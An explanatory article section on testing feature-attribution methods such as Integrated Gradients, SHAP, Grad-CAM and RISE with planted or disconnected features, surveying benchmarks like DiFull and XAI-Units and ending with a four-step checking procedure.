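### Realistic replacements

As an alternative to retraining a convolutional network, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) applies the mask to the network's intermediate layers as well as the input, so that the network processes only the uncovered part of the image. This reduces the bias considerably and gives better LIME explanations than black or grey squares do. Balasubramanian and Feizi also warn that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, since cutting out a bird along its outline leaves a bird-shaped hole.

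Another approach replaces the removed features with realistic content, for example by using a second model to generate a plausible background. The second model takes effort to train and can introduce its own errors. In the text experiments of Hase and colleagues, averaging the prediction over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, and it took too much computation to use in training. Part of that difference in accuracy may not be a fault, since a plausible replacement for "terrible" can be "wonderful", which should change the label.

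Realistic replacements also affect which features get credit. In the small model, when x1 is 1, the only realistic value for x3 is also 1, so filling it in never creates the input (1, 0, 0). The altered model's extra term then has no effect, and the two models get the same scores. But those scores are the conditional SHAP values, (0.5, −1.5, 0.5), so x3 gets credit even in the small model.

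## Experiments that plant features the model cannot use

In the small model, f = 2·x1 + 3·x2, we can see from the formula that x3 is irrelevant. Nobody can do this for a large network. To test whether a method credits irrelevant features, researchers plant a feature that the network can't use, or has no reason to use, and measure the score the method gives it. The planted feature is present and differs from its baseline, so missingness doesn't constrain its score.

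### Cutting the connection

The surest way to make part of an input irrelevant is to remove every route from it to the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, did this in a test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each one through the network's convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classifier. The output for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on any pixel in the other three. They scored each heatmap by the share of positive credit that fell in the right cell:

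L = (positive scores in the cell) / (positive scores in the whole grid)

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and one that spreads credit evenly scores 1/4. The bottom-right photograph had the same class as the top-left one, so a method that highlights anything resembling the class could be detected because it would highlight both.

They produced 2,000 heatmaps per method, using the networks VGG11 and ResNet18. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were all nearly perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output. RISE did poorly because its random masks often keep a disconnected pixel together with pixels that matter, which is also why it gave x3 a score of 1 in the small model.

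Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer, also failed. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions and multiplies the channel's activations by that average. Suppose a channel detects dogs on a 2×2 grid and has an activation of 1 at both the top-left and bottom-right dogs. Only the top-left position feeds the output, so the gradient is 1 there and 0 in the other three cells. The average is 1/4, so both dogs get a score of 1/4. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own position would have given scores of 1 and 0. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average, avoided the error.

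Neither Grad-CAM nor RISE satisfies missingness in the baseline reading, so DiFull didn't fail any method that the axiom would have passed. Passing DiFull isn't strong evidence of faithfulness, since guided backpropagation passed even though its heatmaps hardly change when every weight in the network is randomized. For methods that multiply or pass back ordinary gradients, the zeros follow from the formula, as they do for features at their baseline. Rao and colleagues also note that the test can't be used to check how a method divides credit within the correct cell.

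An older test, the Grid Pointing Game, uses the same score but leaves all four photographs connected to the output. Gradient methods applied to the input pixels did badly on it, with positive scores almost as likely outside the right cell as inside. But some of the credit outside the right cell may be faithful. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, for example, features of one can raise the output for the other. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for vision transformers, still uses the Grid Pointing Game for evaluation. A version of DiFull for transformers would have to block attention between the photographs, because attention lets every part of an image affect every other part.

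Rao and colleagues also found that blurring Integrated Gradients heatmaps greatly improved their results on the connected grids. On DiFull the blurred heatmaps did slightly worse, because blurring spread credit across the borders between photographs. Blurring can also spread credit to pixels at their baseline, so blurred Integrated Gradients no longer satisfies missingness.

### Writing the model by hand

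Another way to be certain which features a model uses is to set its weights by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this for a set of small neural networks, each paired with synthetic data and designed to test one kind of behavior. They compare this approach to software unit tests, which check one function at a time. Training a network on synthetic data would be less reliable, because equally accurate networks can use different features, as the small model and 2·x3 + 3·x2 do.

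One of their networks has features that can't affect its predicted probabilities. These features add the same amount c to the logit of every class, and the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, cancels it:

exp(zₖ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the two logits are 2·x1 + 5·x3 and 3·x2 + 5·x3. At x = (1, 0, 1) they are 7 and 5, so the first class has a probability of about 0.88. Setting x3 to 0 lowers the logits to 2 and 0 but leaves the probability unchanged. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives x3 a score of 0 if we explain the probability and 5 if we explain the first logit. The 5 is correct for the logit and becomes a false positive only if someone presents it as an explanation of the probability, so this kind of test has to specify which output the method explains.

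Lee and colleagues ran their tests on common methods and found a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements one of them. Handwritten models help expose such problems because the right scores are known, so a wrong score points to the method or its code. With a trained network, a strange score may instead reflect something unusual in the network itself.

### Searching for a patch with no effect

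Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, kept a network trained on ImageNet as it was and searched for an input that it ignores. They started with an image of random noise, which served as the baseline, and added two patches. They optimised the first patch to activate a class a. They optimised the second to activate another class, b, while meeting two conditions on the output for a:

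Φₐ(noise + both patches) = Φₐ(noise + first patch)

Φₐ(noise + second patch) = Φₐ(noise)

With only two patches, the second can join either an empty set or the first patch. If both equations hold, the second patch is a null player for class a and should score zero. The optimisation minimises the squared difference between the two sides of each equation, so the equations hold only approximately.

The researchers generated 1,000 such images and measured the share of total credit given to the null patch. A lower share is better. The last column shows whether the method's formula guarantees zero credit for a feature at a single baseline.

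| Method | Score of the null patch | Satisfies the baseline reading |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | No |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | No |
| IBA | 0.211 | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | No |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | No |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | No |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | No |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | Yes |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and IBA adds noise to hidden features to find which ones the prediction depends on. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT's rules, came last even though it satisfies missingness and the three best methods don't. The ranking is easier to trust than the exact figures, since a share of the total can exceed 1 only if negative scores elsewhere reduce that total.

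A high score for the null patch isn't always a false positive, because its pixels may have individual effects that cancel. Suppose the output is 2a + p − q, where a is the useful patch and p and q are two pixels of the null patch. All three equal 1, and their baselines are 0. Adding or removing p and q together doesn't change the output, yet Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give scores of (2, 1, −1). Summing the signed scores gives the null patch 0, but summing absolute values gives it 2 out of 4, or half the total. The model responds to each pixel, so these scores are faithful if the pixels are the features. Cutting the connection removes this ambiguity because no pixel then has any effect.

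Two further tests weaken the case for the best-performing methods. When the image contained two patches and either was enough for the prediction, Extremal Perturbation tended to credit only one, which is a false negative if both patches deserve credit. When the image contained a single patch that was null for the class being explained, Extremal Perturbation usually highlighted it, and only Grad-CAM reliably avoided it. However, Grad-CAM's task was easier here than in DiFull, because the null patch activated a different class from the one being explained, while the disconnected dog in the grid activated the same one.

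Yang and Kim (2019) had earlier used a similar search in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted a dog into a photograph of a scene and adjusted the dog's pixels until the network's outputs were almost the same as without it. In one example, the output vector had a length of 31.9 and moved by a distance of 0.2. An attribution method passed on an image if its average score for the dog's region changed by less than 10% when the dog was added.

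Most methods gave the region a much higher score in over 80% of the images. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, neither of which satisfies the baseline reading. Integrated Gradients does satisfy it, but clearly highlighted the dog. Yang and Kim suspect that methods fail when they multiply by the input, because the dog is highly visible in the input. That multiplication also gives Integrated Gradients its zeros for missing features, so it may prevent one kind of false positive and cause another. But passing requires only that the region's score stay about the same. If the plain gradient gave the region a high score before the dog appeared, it could pass by giving the dog an equally high one.

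### Training a model that has no reason to use a feature

For their main experiment, Yang and Kim pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten others, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, to make 100,000 images. Every object appeared in every kind of scene, so the object gave no information about the scene. They trained one network to recognise the objects and another to recognise the scenes. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5% when they removed the objects, which suggests that it didn't need them.

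The objects may still have affected the scene network, since removing them increased its confidence in most of the images it had classified correctly. A negative score for the object could therefore be faithful. Yang and Kim allow for this by testing relative importance, which requires the object to score lower than the piece of scene it covers. A random choice of region meets this condition about half the time. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met it most often.

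They also varied how informative the object was. When a dog appeared in every bamboo forest but in no other scene, removing it lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing them lowered that accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's score for the dog fell as the dog became less useful, but guided backpropagation always highlighted the dog's outline.

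A trained network may use features in ways that the designers didn't intend. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) examines a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly matched the label. A network trained on this data did well with the animals alone as well as with the backgrounds alone, so either part could have been responsible for a prediction. The dataset's creators had assumed that high accuracy on the backgrounds alone meant that a network was ignoring the animals.

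To avoid this problem, Zhou and colleagues removed the information in the original features. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A network that relies on the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most

p\* = max(r, 1 − r)

When r = 0.5, the birds give no information about the labels. The photographs that now had a positive label were then altered, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network with an accuracy well above 50% must therefore be using the alteration. With 100 test images per species, the probability of getting 190 out of 200 right by guessing is less than one in 10⁴³.

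Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. A faithful explanation should give nearly all of its credit to the altered region. SHAP did better than the other four methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME), but on average it gave the region only 69% of the credit when the region covered 40% of the image. SHAP satisfies the baseline reading if it uses a single baseline, but it could still give the other 31% to pixels that carried no information about the label.

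Some of that 31% may be faithful, because the design guarantees only that the birds are unrelated to the label. A network can still respond to them without losing much accuracy. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a method meant to explain a network's performance shouldn't highlight such features. They also count the watermark region as important when the watermark is absent, since a network can use its absence to predict the negative class. The methods often detected the watermark's presence better than its absence, which is another example of the problem with informative zeros.

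Their text experiment tested attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a sentence. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

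In another version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were random. When the informative articles came second, they got 12.0% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, the uninformative ones got 12.6%, and other words got the rest. Attention weights come from a softmax, so they are always positive, and even a word the network doesn't use can't score exactly zero. Absent words never enter the calculation, so if we give them a score of zero, attention weights still satisfy the presence reading.

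Some recent tests have weaker guarantees than Zhou and colleagues obtained. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape's pixels as the correct explanation. This is reasonable because the shape determines the label. But if certain backgrounds appeared more often with certain shapes, a network could learn to use the backgrounds, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score lower.

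### Newer benchmarks and language models

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure what a network learned rather than assuming it. An earlier benchmark used artificial birds so that researchers could cleanly remove a part such as a beak or a wing. They extend it to black-and-white images, tables and time series. A component's correct score is the change in the network's output when they remove that component.

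They tested nine widely used methods and found "significant limitations in current techniques". Because the data are synthetic, removing a component produces another realistic input, which avoids most of the distortion that masking causes in photographs.

These correct scores come from occlusion's formula, so occlusion with the same replacement would be perfect by definition. The benchmark also shares occlusion's failure to credit features when either one is enough. For the applicant with both a guarantor and collateral, the correct scores would be zero, and the Shapley values of 1/2 would count as errors. A component that already equals its replacement has a correct score of zero, so this standard of correctness assumes the baseline reading of missingness.

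For language models, Lee and colleagues include a test called Trigger Injection, which uses a mask of the relevant part of the text to measure how much of the attribution falls there. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) plants an entire image as a distraction. The researchers asked a vision-language model text questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and attached an unrelated photograph. They then used transcoders, simpler networks trained to imitate parts of the model, to find the image patches with the highest attributions. Setting those patches to zero hardly changed the probability of the answer.

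This confirms that the highlighted patches didn't matter, but it isn't clear that the method passed. Any ranking of patches has a top few, even if every patch is irrelevant. To rule out a false positive, the researchers would need to show that the patches' scores were close to zero, or at least far smaller than the scores of the words in the question.

An attribution method can also err in the opposite direction, by giving too little credit to a feature that the model uses. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to data on house prices and wine quality and changed the features that they ranked lowest. On average, 26% to 33% of these features affected the predictions or explanations by more than a set tolerance. According to the paper, the ranking may still be right, because even the lowest-ranked feature can matter. In another test, the output failed to change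 in proportion to a feature's score in 33% to 70% of cases. A missingness test wouldn't detect either problem.

### Whether planted features are representative

A pasted dog or a disconnected photograph is unlike most features that people want to explain, so a method might fail these tests and still work well on ordinary data. Yang and Kim reply that their benchmark is easier than ordinary data. A method that fails it is likely to fail harder tests too, though good results on it don't guarantee correct attributions for real images.

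The reply is most convincing for errors that follow from a method's formula, such as those of RISE. It is less convincing for Grad-CAM, whose failure in DiFull required a second object of the same class that the network couldn't use. In a normal network, a second dog usually does affect the "dog" output. Rao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a milder version, DiPart, in which photographs could influence each other's outputs near the borders. The results were very similar to those of DiFull.

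Passing is harder to interpret than failing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* notes that it is trivial to construct some model on which a given test of a model's behavior gives the right answer. A method should be judged on all the models its users might plausibly have. Planted features can also be too easy to see. SHAP found larger watermarks more reliably, but people need explanations most for artefacts they would otherwise overlook.

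Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run. Before explaining the real model, its developers should train a similar one that must use a known feature and check whether the attribution method finds it. They also suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. Using the same architecture and type of data makes the planted case much closer to the real one, though it doesn't remove the objection.

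### A procedure for checking a method

Four checks cover missingness and the errors that it can't detect:

1. **State the baseline.** Give the actual value for each feature, or the background dataset, along with the output being explained. As the recoded loan history showed, "zeros" may not be enough.
2. **Check features at their baseline.** Choose inputs in which some features equal their baseline and confirm that those features score zero, apart from estimation noise.
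3. **Add an input that the model provably ignores.** In a neural network, this can be an extra input whose weights are all zero. Its value must differ from the baseline, or this only repeats the second check. Try random values first, then a copy of an important feature.
4. **Test a zero that matters.** Use a model in which a value of 0 is known to change the output, and check the sign and size of its score. Lee and colleagues provide a model of this kind, with the example of a heart rate of 0.

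The small model at x = (1, 0, 1) can be used for all four. Feature x3 is the ignored copy, and x2 = 0 means the applicant has never repaid a loan. The plain gradient has no baseline, so the table uses zeros in the second check.

| Method and baseline | Scores of x1, x2, x3 | Zero at baseline | Zero for x3 | Nonzero for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, (0, 0, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
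| Integrated Gradients, (0, 1, 0) | 2, −3, 0 | No feature at baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Plain gradient | 2, 3, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| RISE, (0, 0, 0) | 2, 1, 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Conditional SHAP, data | 0.5, −1.5, 0.5 | No feature at baseline | No | Yes |
| Equal division, (0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | Yes | No | No |

The equal division, which splits the change in output among the features that are 1, passes the second check and fails the third. RISE gives x2 a nonzero score, but that score equals the ignored feature's and has the wrong sign for a missing repayment that lowered the output, so the fourth check should test more than whether the score is zero.

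With a baseline of zeros, no method can pass both the second and fourth checks on x2. Changing the baseline of x2 to 1, as in the second row, resolves the conflict. The second check then needs an input where x2 equals 1, such as (1, 1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0, 0) for that input, so it passes all the checks with this baseline.
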